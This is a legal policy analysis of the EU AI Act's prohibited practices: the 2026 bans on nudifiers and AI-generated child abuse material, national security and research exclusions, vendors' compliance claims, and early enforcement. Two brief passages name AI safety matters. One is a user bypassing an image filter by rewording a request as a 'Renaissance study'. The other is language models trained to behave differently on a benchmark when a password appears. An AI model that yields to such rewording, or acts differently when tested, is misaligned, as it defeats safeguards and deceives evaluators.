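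The Court of Justice ruled against Hungary in a different case, which the Commission brought over the 2021 "child protection" law used as the basis for banning Pride. According to ILGA-Europe's *Infringement ruling tests whether Magyar will Put pro-EU commitments into practice*, the Court found breaches of the GDPR and the right to data protection, among others. That case began before the AI Act existed and did not settle how Article 5 applies to the later facial recognition rules.

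After Hungarian voters replaced Orbán's government with one led by Péter Magyar, police allowed Budapest Pride in June 2026, although the law behind the previous year's ban was still in force (Czene, 2026, *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*). In *Szabad a Pride, de érvényben maradtak a jogszabályok*, Kárpáti relayed a warning from the news site EUobserver that the rules allowing biometric surveillance also remained.

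On 13 October 2026 parliament repealed the 2021 provisions against "portrayal or promotion" of homosexuality, which removed the main legal ground for banning Pride. Robson's account of the vote does not mention facial recognition. The 2025 rules cover every petty offence, so the repeal alone would not stop police from using facial recognition against people at another banned demonstration.

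## How the list is changed: the 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse material

Only a new law can change the list in Article 5. The Commission has to propose it, and Parliament and the Council have to agree on the text, as they did for the Act. The high-risk list in Annex III is easier to change, because Article 7 lets the Commission amend it by delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects. The Commission may add a use in one of the annex's eight areas, such as employment or policing, if that use is at least as risky as those already listed. It may remove a use that no longer poses a high risk, as long as people remain equally well protected.

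The difference is reasonable, since a ban takes a product off the market and carries the Act's highest fines. But it makes the list of bans slow to update. To compensate, Article 112 requires the Commission to assess once a year whether either list needs to change, and to report to Parliament and the Council.

### The first yearly review

The first of these reviews, the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), is dated 20 May 2026 and numbered COM(2026) 234. The Act entered into force in August 2024, so the review was about nine months late if "once a year" means that the first was due within a year of that date.

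The Act sets criteria for adding to Annex III but none for adding to Article 5, so the Commission derived its own from the purpose of the bans. It considers a new ban only if at least two conditions are met:

1. A new or emerging AI practice undermines EU values or fundamental rights, and Article 5 does not already cover it.
2. A gap in regulation remains despite other EU laws.

The second condition is stricter than the one lawmakers applied in 2024. For example, the Commission believes data protection law already made untargeted scraping of faces unlawful, so the ban on it might have failed this condition. The Commission keeps some discretion by adding that other laws have different enforcement mechanisms and may not deal with the whole risk.

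It gathered evidence from three sources, all in the first half of 2025 or shortly afterwards. At a meeting in May 2025, most of the member states present saw no need to change the list, and nine confirmed this in writing. They thought it was too early for a change because the bans had applied for only a few months and nobody was enforcing them yet.

A public consultation in June and July 2025 drew 547 responses. Slightly more than 10% of respondents proposed new bans, and most did not ask the European Commission to remove existing ones. The Commission reports that a significant number thought the list was sufficient, but it counted everyone who skipped the question as satisfied. The consultation was mainly about high-risk systems, so many may have skipped the question for lack of interest.

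The Commission also screened 3,791 incidents from an OECD database, dated January 2024 to May 2025. It found that almost half were outside the AI Act or adequately covered by other EU laws. It judged that about 30% deserved a closer look, and roughly two-thirds of those, or some 760 incidents, concerned practices that Article 5 banned or that might belong in it. The database uses software to collect mostly press reports from around the world, so its counts reflect which harms attract attention more than how common those harms are in Europe.

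### What the Commission flagged but did not propose to ban

The review picked out several practices for further monitoring.

| Practice | Who or what raised it | Why the Commission did not propose a ban |
|---|---|---|
| Developing or spreading malware | One member state | Other EU laws, such as those on cyberattacks, seemed sufficient |
| Companion and mental health chatbots | Consultation respondents; one member state asked about high-risk status for self-help chatbots | Points (a) and (b) may cover the most harmful ones, and more evidence is needed |
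| Manipulative interfaces and addictive design | Consultation respondents | Points (a) and (b) cover the worst cases, and consumer and platform law may cover others |
| Scams and financial fraud | Consultation respondents and the incident database | Points (a) and (b) may apply if the financial harm is significant |
| Emotion recognition in migration | Consultation respondents | No evidence that the high-risk rules are too weak |

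The reason given for emotion recognition in migration is the weakest. The high-risk duties had not begun, so there could be no evidence of how well they protect migrants. They now begin only in December 2027, so several more yearly reviews could reach the same conclusion.

The reasoning on addictive design is better but incomplete, because much addictive design does each user too little harm for points (a) and (b) to apply. On scams, the Commission wants to see how national authorities interpret "significant" financial harm before deciding whether a gap exists.

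The review found one clear gap, concerning AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The European Commission concluded that points (a) and (b) do not cover these systems, because the systems do not manipulate victims into harmful behaviour. For example, the user of a "nudifier", an app that edits a photograph to make the person in it look naked, already knows what he wants, and the woman in the photograph makes no decision that the app could distort.

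### From the Grok scandal to a ban

By the time the review appeared, negotiators had agreed to close this gap. They were responding to images made with Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI supplies on the social network X. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes of women and girls after Grok became able to edit pictures in late December 2025. Users generated thousands of nude images, some of them of minors, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

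In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. X also faced scrutiny under the GDPR. These laws mostly cover what a platform spreads and how it handles personal data, not whether a company may supply a nudification tool. Euronews reports that no single EU law specifically prohibited nudification, and quotes Michael McNamara, an Irish member of Parliament, on the "big lack of legal certainty". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, later said that removing content after the harm is done "is not nearly enough", according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

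A suitable bill was already under discussion, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act and postpone some duties. The proposal contained no new bans, but Parliament added one on nudifiers through an amendment from the Greens, according to the group's *AI nudifier ban will protect women and children in EU*. Child protection organisations also saw the bill as an opportunity. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* describes a joint campaign for a global ban with groups including the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse images. The charity says it found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

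Some governments worried about timing. In comments that the Council of the European Union (2026) collected in February and March, one called for action on what was probably this ban, but did not want to delay the Omnibus. It was also waiting for the Council's lawyers to assess whether the bill could include the proposal.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to May 2025 | The period of the incidents in the Commission's review, which include sexual deepfakes of adults and minors |
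| 19 November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Omnibus without new bans |
| Late December 2025 | Grok gains picture editing |
| January 2026 | The Commission opens its investigation into X |
| 7 May 2026 | Negotiators for Parliament and the Council agree on the Omnibus, including the bans |
| 20 May 2026 | The Commission adopts its first yearly review |
| June 2026 | Parliament approves the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57 |
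| 24 July 2026 | The EU publishes the law |
| 2 December 2026 | The two bans begin to apply |

The vote count comes from Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*.

The bans began to apply just over eleven months after Grok's new feature appeared, and negotiators took a little over four of those months to reach a deal. The original eight bans took almost four years from the Commission's proposal until they began to apply. But sexual deepfakes were causing harm before Grok's feature. They were among the incidents the Commission had collected up to May 2025, so the delay from the first public harms was at least eighteen months, and nearly three years if the earliest cases date from the beginning of 2024.

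The yearly review contributed little to the ban. The incidents it covers and its consultation both predate the scandal, and thirteen days after the deal it still described the gap as something to analyse further. The ban arrived quickly because the scandal coincided with a bill that lawmakers had to pass before August 2026, when the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

Digital rights groups criticised how the bans were added. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* calls the harms "real and severe" but objects that lawmakers put the bans in a bill presented as technical simplification, although the Act has its own review mechanism. It also warns that a high-profile ban should not distract from the safeguards the same law delays or weakens. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint paper by nine organisations, gives the full argument.

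The procedural objection is not very strong, because the yearly review cannot change Article 5. A separate bill would still have had to follow, and more people would have suffered in the meantime. The complaint about priorities is more persuasive, because emotion recognition of migrants did go through the review and the only result was further monitoring.

### What the two bans cover

Point (ba) concerns AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexually explicit activities, without consent. Point (bb) concerns systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material, as defined in a 2011 EU directive. On their own, these points could ban almost every capable image generator, because a determined user could probably get it to produce such a picture. New paragraph 1a therefore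 limits both bans.

A provider breaches them by supplying a system in either of two situations:

- The system's intended purpose is to make the prohibited material.
- The system's design, training or features make such material a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that the provider observes or others report.

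"Reproducible" presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain again. A provider can win on the second alternative by showing either that its system does not readily make such material or that its safeguards are good enough.

A deployer breaches the bans only by using a system for the purpose of making the material. According to recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's amending law, this includes using a lawful system for that purpose or bypassing its safeguards. A deployer who produces the material by accident does not breach the bans. An advertising agency may keep using a badly protected image generator for ordinary work, even though the provider should not have supplied it.

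People who use an AI system for purely personal purposes are not deployers, so a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home is probably outside Article 5. That case has to be handled under criminal law. Stanciuc therefore goes too far in writing that anyone who uses an app to make such images is covered.

Consent under point (ba) must be freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit, and it must cover the particular generation or manipulation. A woman who agreed to pose nude for a photographer has not agreed to have an AI system generate more pictures of her. Under recital 12, the provider of a system intended for making intimate images of real people should distribute it in a way that reliably collects and proves the consent of the people depicted. A box where the user declares that the other person has agreed would hardly do this.

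The next table applies recital 12's explanation of realism and permitted edits to pictures and recordings of adults made without their consent.

| What the system produces | Does point (ba) cover it? |
|---|---|
| A colleague's holiday photograph with her clothes removed | Yes |
| A sex scene with a singer's cloned voice | Yes |
| A lifelike nude of a politician standing on the moon | Yes, because only the person has to look realistic |
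| A lifelike picture of the politician in a bikini | No, because it shows no intimate parts |
| A nude cartoon of the politician | No |
| A lifelike nude of someone who does not exist | No |
| A real nude photograph with a new background or better contrast | No |
| A real topless photograph turned into a full nude | Yes |

Recital 12 expressly excludes partial nudity that reveals no intimate parts, as in the bikini example. This leaves a considerable gap, because a tool that puts women in revealing swimwear without their consent can humiliate them in much the same way as the banned tools.

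The exception for minor edits, in paragraph 1b, has a possible flaw. Under it, a system does not "manipulate" material if it neither increases the exposure of any depicted intimate parts nor alters the nature of any depicted sexual activities. Consider an app that puts a journalist's face on the body of an actor in a pornographic film. The film shows as much of the body as before and the activities are the same, so a provider could claim the exception. That argument should fail, because the app has generated new material of the journalist, who was not in the film, and because recital 12 gives only "mere enhancement" such as added text or brightness as examples. Still, lawmakers could have avoided the problem by making the test whether the edit exposes *the person concerned*.

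Point (bb) is stricter in several respects. It covers wholly synthetic images, so an authority does not have to identify a victim. Consent is irrelevant, and the exception for minor edits does not apply. Point (bb) does make an exception where national law recognises a right to make the material. Recital 13 mentions police investigations and testing whether a system complies with the ban. Testers need this exception because they cannot easily find out whether a model will produce abuse images without trying to make it do so. But because the exception depends on national law, a developer with teams in several countries may find that the same test is lawful in one and a crime in another.

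### Is "reasonable and adequate" too vague?

The articles do not define "reasonable and adequate", although a provider that misjudges the phrase risks a very large fine. Recital 12 partly clarifies the phrase by requiring measures to be reasonable for the specific system. They are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material, taking into account known and reasonably foreseeable ways around them. The recital's examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and outputs, detecting abuse and letting people report it.

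From this, a provider can tell what kind of evidence to collect, such as test results and a comparison with competitors' safeguards, but not how many failures are too many. The recital is also more lenient than the article, which requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the material. Suppose users make 100,000 attempts a day and a filter stops 99.9% of them, so 100 succeed. The provider can argue that it has sufficiently reduced the likelihood, while an authority can argue that a system producing 100 abusive images a day does not reliably prevent them. If the recital and the article cannot be reconciled, the article prevails.

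A more precise rule, such as a fixed list of safeguards, may be easy to defeat within a year and would show abusers what to work around. The reference to the state of the art lets the standard rise without another amendment to Article 5. A provider can therefore fall below the standard without changing its product, which is a bigger problem for a company that has already distributed copies of its system than for one that runs it online.

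The article therefore probably had to be vague, but the Commission could have issued its guidance earlier. Providers had just over four months between the law's publication and the start of the bans, and the Commission published draft guidelines only on the day the bans began. A fair authority would take this into account in early borderline cases.

### Testing the bans on four systems

*A purpose-built nudifier* is the simplest case, such as a website that invites visitors to upload a photograph of any woman and "see her without clothes". Its intended purpose is to make the prohibited images, so it breaches point (ba) however good its other safeguards are. A consent requirement in the terms of use would not help, because the advertising points to the opposite purpose. If the site also accepts photographs of children, point (bb) applies too.

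The ban is less effective against the pages that lead people to such tools. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 50 members, 46 of them women, depicted in or associated with sexual deepfakes. Only eight appeared in manipulated images still online. The headline figure of one in six women members therefore mostly reflects other traces, such as search results for deleted pages. But 22 members appeared on "gateway" pages, which place a link to a nudifier next to a politician's portrait or biography. These pages are not AI systems, but Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover them.

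*A general image generator whose filters users bypass* is harder to assess. Suppose a company's website offers one that refuses direct requests for nudes, but a user gets past the filter by describing the picture as a "Renaissance study". The user breaches the ban if he is a deployer. AlgorithmWatch (2026) had argued that a provider with appropriate safeguards should not be liable when someone else defeats them, and AlgorithmWatch's *How to actually protect against digital sexualized violence* proposed that those who deliberately remove safeguards should be liable instead.

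The final text largely follows this approach but does not give the provider complete immunity. The provider has to anticipate foreseeable tricks, and rewording a request is among the most obvious. It has a good defence if its filter met the state of the art and it blocks the trick soon after the first reports. If the trick still works a month later, the defence probably fails because the provider has not corrected reported misuse.

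If the ban had applied in late December 2025, Grok would have been an easier case. Ordinary users obtained the images in large numbers through a feature that X offered, so the outcome was plainly reproducible, and xAI would have struggled to show that its safeguards were adequate.

The developer of an *open-weight model* publishes its trained parameters, so anyone can download, run and change it. Downloaded copies lose the filters on the developer's servers but keep the protection of cleaned training data and refusal training, at least until someone retrains the model. Whether the developer has breached the ban may depend on how much work retraining takes, because the ban applies only if the outcome is possible "without requiring significant technical modification".

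The law does not define "significant". Deleting one line of code that switches on a safety filter should not count. Retraining the model on thousands of explicit images probably should. A user who takes a few minutes to install a small add-on that someone else trained falls between the two. The add-on's maker did significant work, but the user did not. If such add-ons are already common when the developer releases the model, an authority could reasonably say that the outcome was foreseeable and required no significant modification.

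The developer also cannot correct copies already on other people's computers. Under Recital 12, corrective measures only have to be reasonable given how the developer released the system, and the recital mentions open-source releases. The developer could, for instance, fix the next version and warn users. It might also argue that it published only a model, while Article 5 bans AI systems. That argument is weaker if it supplied the model with an interface for making pictures.

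AlgorithmWatch feared that the ban could restrict open-source AI too much, while Shultz and colleagues want it to fully cover the misuse of open-weight models. The ban's text is closer to AlgorithmWatch's position. The strongest liability falls on whoever turns an open model into a nudifier and supplies it, because that person becomes the provider of a system with a prohibited purpose. Such people are often anonymous, so this approach may be fair to the original model's developers but do little for victims.

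*A medical simulator* that makes intimate images on purpose can fall under the bans even if its use is legitimate. If a hospital uses AI to turn a patient's scans into a lifelike model of her body before pelvic surgery, the model shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, because the hospital knows who she is. The hospital therefore needs her explicit consent to generate the model, and her general agreement to the operation may not be specific enough. A simulator that shows students the anatomy of an invented adult falls outside point (ba) because nobody is identifiable.

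If the patient is unconscious after an accident and cannot consent, Recital 12 exceptionally allows medical professionals to use such a system for diagnosis and treatment, within medical and data protection law. The article contains no such exception, but a court is unlikely to read the ban as stopping surgeons from saving her life. The hospital could not rely on the recital to show her model to students, because teaching is neither diagnosis nor treatment.

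## Exclusions, redesign and relabelling: how systems stay outside the bans

A company doesn't always have to abandon a product that comes close to a prohibited practice. The AI Act excludes some systems altogether, such as purely military ones. If the Act does apply, the company can lawfully avoid the ban by redesigning the product so that it no longer meets one of the ban's conditions. Keeping the banned practice and changing only its name or description is evasion, and the ban still applies.

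Suppose a firm has built software that scores call-centre agents' moods from their voices. The table shows how three decisions would affect the firm's position under the ban on emotion recognition at work.

| What the firm does | Its position | How an inspector could check |
|---|---|---|
| Tests the software in its own laboratory and supplies it to nobody | Excluded as research and development | Ask for contracts and customer accounts, and find out whether any manager sees the scores |
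| Discards the audio and scores only the transcript | Avoidance, on the Commission's reading of the ban | Have an actor read one script calmly and then angrily; the score should stay the same |
| Renames the mood score "engagement" | Evasion | Run the same recordings through the old and new versions and compare the scores |

These checks examine the system's inputs and outputs, because its name is weak evidence of what it does. An inspector should also test the version that customers use, since a system can be built to behave differently during tests. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Policy*, recall that Volkswagen installed "defeat devices" that reduced its cars' emissions during tests. They also cite researchers who trained language models to perform differently on a benchmark when the prompt contained a password.

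Yew and colleagues focus mainly on conduct between avoidance and evasion, which they call "avoision". It complies with the letter of a law but defeats the law's purpose, and it saves the company money. In one of their examples, Chrysler imported a car as a passenger vehicle to get a tax break, then removed the rear seats so that the car counted as a light truck under more lenient environmental rules.

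Switching from voice to transcripts could be avoision if managers still learn how their staff feel. The switch is lawful as long as the courts accept the Commission's reading of the ban. But EU courts also consider a law's purpose, so a company that relies on wording alone takes more of a risk than the example of Chrysler's seats might suggest.

### National security and defence

Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that companies or authorities supply or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion depends on the purpose, not on who runs the system. In one of the European Commission's examples, an intelligence agency hires a private operator to gather intelligence with live facial recognition. That use is outside the Act, so the ban in point (h) does not apply to it.

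The Court of Justice defines national security as protecting the essential functions of the state and the fundamental interests of society, for instance against terrorism. This definition does not cover road safety or the administration of justice. The Court has held that a government cannot escape EU law merely by saying that a measure protects national security.

The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion further. A company that offers one facial recognition system to both police and intelligence services must meet the Act's obligations for providers. If an army lends a system to the police or to a humanitarian mission, even temporarily, whoever uses it for the new purpose must first check that it complies. The Act also covers the activities of Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency.

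Terrorism is the difficult case because preventing it is both police work and national security. The Commission says that the Act applies whenever authorities use AI to prevent or investigate crimes, or to protect public security. Police who use live facial recognition to look for a terrorist therefore need permission from a court or independent authority, while an intelligence service looking for the same person may not need it. An inspector would have to find out who ordered the search and what happened to the results. If officers also used the results to arrest shoplifters, the purpose was not exclusively national security. The inspector could have trouble proving this, because the relevant documents may well be secret.

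### How governments won the national security exclusion

The governments' demands are unusually well documented because Investigate Europe journalists obtained more than 100 documents from closed meetings of member states' ambassadors. In *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) report that on 18 November 2022 France's representative said the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Eight other governments, including those of Italy, Sweden and Hungary, backed France at a later meeting.

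The word "maintained" is accurate, because France led the defence of an exclusion that already existed. Slovenia's compromise text had contained it a year before the French demand. In October 2022 the Czech Republic, which then chaired the Council, treated it as settled. According to Biometric Update's *EU Parliament meeting shows facial recognition still at the center*, the Czechs argued in a paper that a separate international convention on AI should leave out national security because the AI Act already did.

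Parliament resisted until late in the negotiations. Biometric Update's *AI Act exemptions, cut-outs and broad mandates top issues* reports that in October 2023 Parliament's negotiator, Dragoș Tudorache, listed the law enforcement exemptions governments wanted as one of three main obstacles to a deal. He said they also wanted exemptions tied to national security. An anonymous source in Parliament later told Maggiore and colleagues that the battle over the exclusion "was one of the toughest and we lost it".

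The minutes also show governments working to weaken individual bans. In November 2023 France wrote that police should still be able to search for violent extremists by signs of their religious or political beliefs, such as a badge. Greece wanted an explicit exclusion for prisons and border zones, and Spain's ambassador defended predictive policing as an important tool. France also warned that companies might move to regions where fundamental rights "did not play a role". The governments of France, Greece, Portugal and Italy did not respond to the journalists' requests for comment.

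Experts disagree about how much the exclusion will matter:

- Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital rights lawyer, expects little effect in practice. An exception in the AI Act does not make a practice lawful, he argues, because national constitutions and other laws still protect people's rights.
- Rosamunde van Brakel of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel replies that oversight usually begins only after a violation, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain.
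- Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thinks the exclusion conflicts with rulings in which the Court of Justice held that private companies remain subject to EU law when they keep customer data for national security.

Vogiatzoglou's argument is stronger on what counts as national security than on who can rely on the exclusion. The Court interprets national security narrowly, but the AI Act expressly applies the exclusion to any type of entity, so a private contractor can point to clear wording in its favour.

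Maggiore and colleagues go too far in warning that police with national security concerns could now "freely" target climate demonstrations. Two weeks later, the Commission's guidelines confirmed that ordinary policing, including the protection of public security, remains subject to the Act. A government would have to show that monitoring the protest served national security alone. *When national security becomes a shield for evading AI accountability*, published by Tech Policy Press, reports that Hungary had not tried to defend its facial recognition law on national security grounds, but warns that governments can easily justify such practices this way.

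Statewatch's *EU’s secretive “security AI” plans need critical, democratic scrutiny, says new report* argues more broadly that the Act is full of loopholes for security agencies. One of its examples, the long transition period for authorities' high-risk systems, is a real weakness but does not delay the bans.

### Research, personal use and foreign authorities

Two exclusions in the Act protect research. The first covers work before release, so a developer may experiment with manipulative techniques that would be illegal in a consumer app. The second covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The European Commission gives the example of a study of how people respond to subliminal or deceptive stimuli from AI.

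Neither exclusion lets a developer test a banned practice on the public. In another of the Commission's examples, a city wants to test facial recognition in its streets during carnival and recruits volunteers for the system to identify. The exclusion for research before release doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, so the city must comply with the Act's rules for such systems unless it uses a regulatory sandbox (a supervised testing programme) or the Act's special procedure for real-world tests.

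Yew and colleagues point out that the exclusion for scientific research does not clearly leave out commercial research, and that data or models from a company's research team can "leak" into its products. Such leaks may matter less for Article 5 than they suggest, because a product must comply when it is released, wherever its parts came from. The exclusion also requires research to be the "sole" purpose, which it no longer is when an employer measures its staff's emotions for a study and shows the scores to their managers.

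The Commission says the exclusion for personal use covers someone who uses facial recognition to control who enters their home, even if they have to send some of the footage to the police. It also covers an autistic person who uses an emotion recognition system in private life. But the exclusion applies only to the user, so the company that sells the system must still comply.

People who regularly earn money from an activity cannot call it personal, so a freelance journalist is a deployer. The Commission thinks the same applies to people who use AI to commit crimes, even if they gain nothing from them. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home may therefore fall within point (ba) if national law treats that as a crime. But the Commission's guidelines predate point (ba), and a court might find it hard to see a cruel act in someone's bedroom as anything other than personal and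 non-professional.

The Act also excludes foreign public authorities and international organisations that use AI while cooperating with the EU or its member states on policing or justice. For example, a foreign police force might identify a suspect with AI and send the name to police in the EU under a treaty. The exclusion applies only if the foreign country or organisation provides adequate safeguards for people's rights, and market surveillance authorities have to assess whether it does. The police who receive the name remain responsible for using it in line with EU law.

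Releasing a system as open source does not exempt it from Article 5. The Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other rules, but not systems that fall under a ban.

### MorphCast leaves the EU and returns

MorphCast, an American company, sells software that uses a camera to infer people's emotions from their faces. In September 2025 the company said in the privacy notice for its Zoom add-on that it did not offer its services in certain jurisdictions. The EU was presumably one of them, because MorphCast's *Policy Regarding the European Union and the EU AI Act*, updated in May 2026, says the company has "resumed" offering its products there.

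Under MorphCast's *Terms Of Use* (2026), the company's authorisation service may also check where a customer is running the product, and the emotion engine will not start in a restricted territory. Customers cannot simply ignore this block, so it is more reliable than a contract term.

MorphCast explains its position on the EU by citing proposals to postpone the high-risk duties and new guidance from European authorities. Those changes matter for lawful uses, such as measuring how viewers react to a video, but they did not relax the ban on emotion recognition at work and in education. MorphCast also says that its core technology was on the market before the Act entered into force and has not changed substantially since. This could help under the transitional rules for high-risk systems, but it would not help an employer who uses the software on staff today, because the bans also cover the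 use of older systems.

MorphCast's terms prohibit customers from using its products in ways that the Act expressly bans, but the clause on workplaces is narrower than Article 5. It forbids customers to infer workers' emotions for employment, disciplinary, performance or dismissal decisions. A manager who measured the mood of a team meeting out of curiosity would comply with that clause and still breach Article 5(1)(f). The clause on students has a similar gap. Other parts of the terms are stricter than the Act. For example, they ban manipulation without any test of significant harm.

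This gap matters because MorphCast also sells a Zoom add-on that measures attention, engagement and emotion during meetings and webinars. A company could lawfully use it on its own customers at a sales webinar but not on its staff. The terms make each MorphCast customer solely responsible for complying with the law where it uses the product, and one that reads only the clause on workplaces could easily misjudge which uses are lawful. This does not show that any MorphCast customer has used the add-on unlawfully.

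MorphCast adds that it does not process biometric data that can identify a particular person. That may matter under the GDPR, but the Commission reads the ban on emotion recognition as applying whether or not the data can identify someone.

### Text instead of voice

EdgeTier sells software that checks the quality of customer service. Its *EU Artificial Intelligence Act 2024* explains why the company believes its "Agent Empathy" score is outside the ban. The software searches transcripts of calls, chats and emails for recommended phrases, such as ones telling customers that the agent understands how they feel. EdgeTier argues that the software uses no biometric data and does not try to infer what the agent feels, and that supervisors decide whether to act on the results.

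The first reason holds under the Commission's reading of Article 5(1)(f), but EdgeTier presents that reading as the text of the article, which doesn't mention biometric data. The second reason would matter more if a court extended the ban to text. An agent can say "I understand" while feeling nothing, so software that only finds the phrase infers no emotion, much like software that only counts smiles. The third reason is irrelevant because the ban doesn't depend on whether a human reviews the score. Human review also wouldn't settle whether the product is high-risk as a tool for evaluating workers.

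EdgeTier's product has a text-only design, but it is not an example of a firm replacing voice analysis with text to avoid the ban. No named vendor is known to have made that switch because of Article 5, although it would be an obvious step.

### Stress, well-being and engagement

NuraLogix's DeepAffex software estimates anxiety and mental stress from signals in a video of someone's face. NuraLogix's *EU AI Act Notice* says customers must treat both measures as emotion recognition when they use them to infer emotions or intentions. Customers may not use them for that purpose at work or in education without a documented medical or safety exception. A vendor could instead try to escape the ban on emotion recognition by describing anxiety as a health measure.

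NuraLogix also requires customers to record which measures they have switched on, which version they run and what notice they give people. An inspector could use these records to check whether an employer had disabled the anxiety score or only hidden it from the screen.

The claim that other vendors relabel banned products is common but poorly documented. In *EU AI Act Shock*, an opinion piece for the trade publication UC Today, Scott (2026) says that many vendors still sell tools that read agents' moods, sometimes as "wellbeing" dashboards. Scott adds that some hope regulators will accept "expression detection" as different from inferring emotions, and that a handful have quietly removed sentiment and engagement features from their European products. These claims are plausible, but Scott names no vendor or product, so an authority could use them for little more than deciding where to look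 first.

### Passing the bans on to customers

Several firms leave much of Article 5 compliance to their customers. OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's prohibited practices requirements* lists the prohibited practices, including emotion recognition at work and in education. Beyond Presence, which sells conversational video avatars, goes further in its *EU AI Act*. It calls its systems "use-case agnostic" and says that customers must classify their own applications because they decide what the avatars are for.

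That description is partly fair for a general tool. The maker of an avatar cannot know whether a customer will use it to sell shoes or interview job applicants, but the maker can test whether the avatar manipulates people. In the Commission's view, contract terms alone would therefore not be enough.

The voice company Hume AI uses more general wording. Its *Terms of Service*, updated in October 2026, forbid illegal use and the upload of "special categories" of data under the GDPR. The rule on data may not stop an employer from uploading recordings of its staff, since a voice recording generally falls into those categories only if someone processes it to identify the speaker or it reveals something sensitive, such as an illness. The employer would therefore have to know about Article 5 to see that the rule against illegal use applies. The same page advertises a model that answers "any question,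 straight from audio". A customer may supply the banned purpose simply by asking such a model how an employee feels.

Yew and colleagues call this kind of arrangement "finger-pointing" when firms use it to shed duties. They describe how students asked Microsoft about their data under the GDPR, and Microsoft argued that the school was responsible for answering. They also warn that providers have an incentive to define a system's intended purpose narrowly, because a customer who changes the purpose can take on the provider's duties. That incentive is strongest for high-risk systems.

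### Loopholes that no firm is known to have used

A company could also claim that its product is not an AI system, or that it does not use AI in the EU. Yew and colleagues describe several ways to design a product to support such a claim, but acknowledge that there is little documentation of firms responding to the Act in this way. No firm is known to have used the routes below to escape Article 5.

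| Route | What the firm would argue | Weakness of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Add a human who makes the final decision | The software only gives advice, so it has no real autonomy | The Act's definition of an AI system includes systems that produce recommendations |
| Add a layer of ordinary software | Fixed rules produce the final score, so the product is not AI | The AI system is still inside, and the Commission's reading of "use" can include building it into a larger system |
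| Put a person or program outside the EU between the AI and its users | Only a human decision or a rule-based result reaches the EU | The Act also covers deployers based in the EU, and its preamble aims to prevent this kind of circumvention |

Suppose a Spanish call centre sends its recordings to a contractor abroad. The contractor's AI scores each agent's anger, and an analyst turns the scores into a weekly letter to the manager. If the call centre decided to use the system and controls how the contractor uses it, it is probably a deployer based in the EU, so the analyst makes no difference to whether the ban applies. If it only buys the letters, an inspector would have to compare them with the scores to see how much the analyst added. The analyst may only have copied the software's conclusions, as Yew and colleagues note that people tend to rely too heavily on AI advice.

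The closest documented case to avoidance comes from the United States. Yew and colleagues report that Workday, which makes recruitment software, has proposed AI rules that would apply only where AI is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Such rules could leave out products that merely combine signals for a human recruiter. Workday was lobbying for a narrower law rather than avoiding an existing one.

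In a lawsuit under Illinois's biometric privacy law, Google argued that the law did not apply because it processed the photographs on remote servers. The court refused to dismiss the case, emphasizing that Illinois residents had taken the photographs and uploaded them from an Illinois internet address.

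## Enforcement so far

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). By then the eight original bans had applied for eighteen months. The enforcement record covers about four months for the older bans and a few days for the two new ones.

Stories on many websites about "first fines" for banned practices in early 2026 are probably false. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), its first yearly review of the bans, states that the rules for enforcing them did not yet apply in May and that member states were still naming their authorities. The rules on penalties had applied since August 2025, so a country with its own law in place could perhaps have acted earlier, but a real fine would come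 from a named authority.

### National authorities and complaints

The EU already uses market surveillance authorities to check ordinary products, and the AI Act extends that system to AI. Each member state must appoint at least one authority. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, these authorities can monitor systems remotely, obtain a provider's documents, data sets and source code, order corrections and impose penalties. Access to the code could show, for example, whether call-centre software analyses an employee's tone of voice or only her words. The European Data Protection Supervisor does the same job for EU institutions and agencies.

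Under Article 85, anyone with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act can complain to an authority. The complainant does not have to be a victim, so a trade union can report an employer and a company can report a competitor. The Commission expects complaints to be essential to enforcement, which is realistic, because outsiders can rarely see what software a manager or a benefits office runs. But an authority only has to take a complaint into account, and Article 85 does not give the complainant a right to a decision.

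### When a banned system is on sale in several countries

Suppose Lithuania's authority finds that a tenant-screening score breaches the ban on social scoring, and landlords in Poland and Germany use the same product. Articles 79 and 81 of the Act set out the procedure:

1. The authority orders the firm to correct, withdraw or recall the system within 15 working days at most, and informs the Commission and the other member states.
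2. If the firm does not comply, the authority restricts or prohibits the system in Lithuania and notifies the others.
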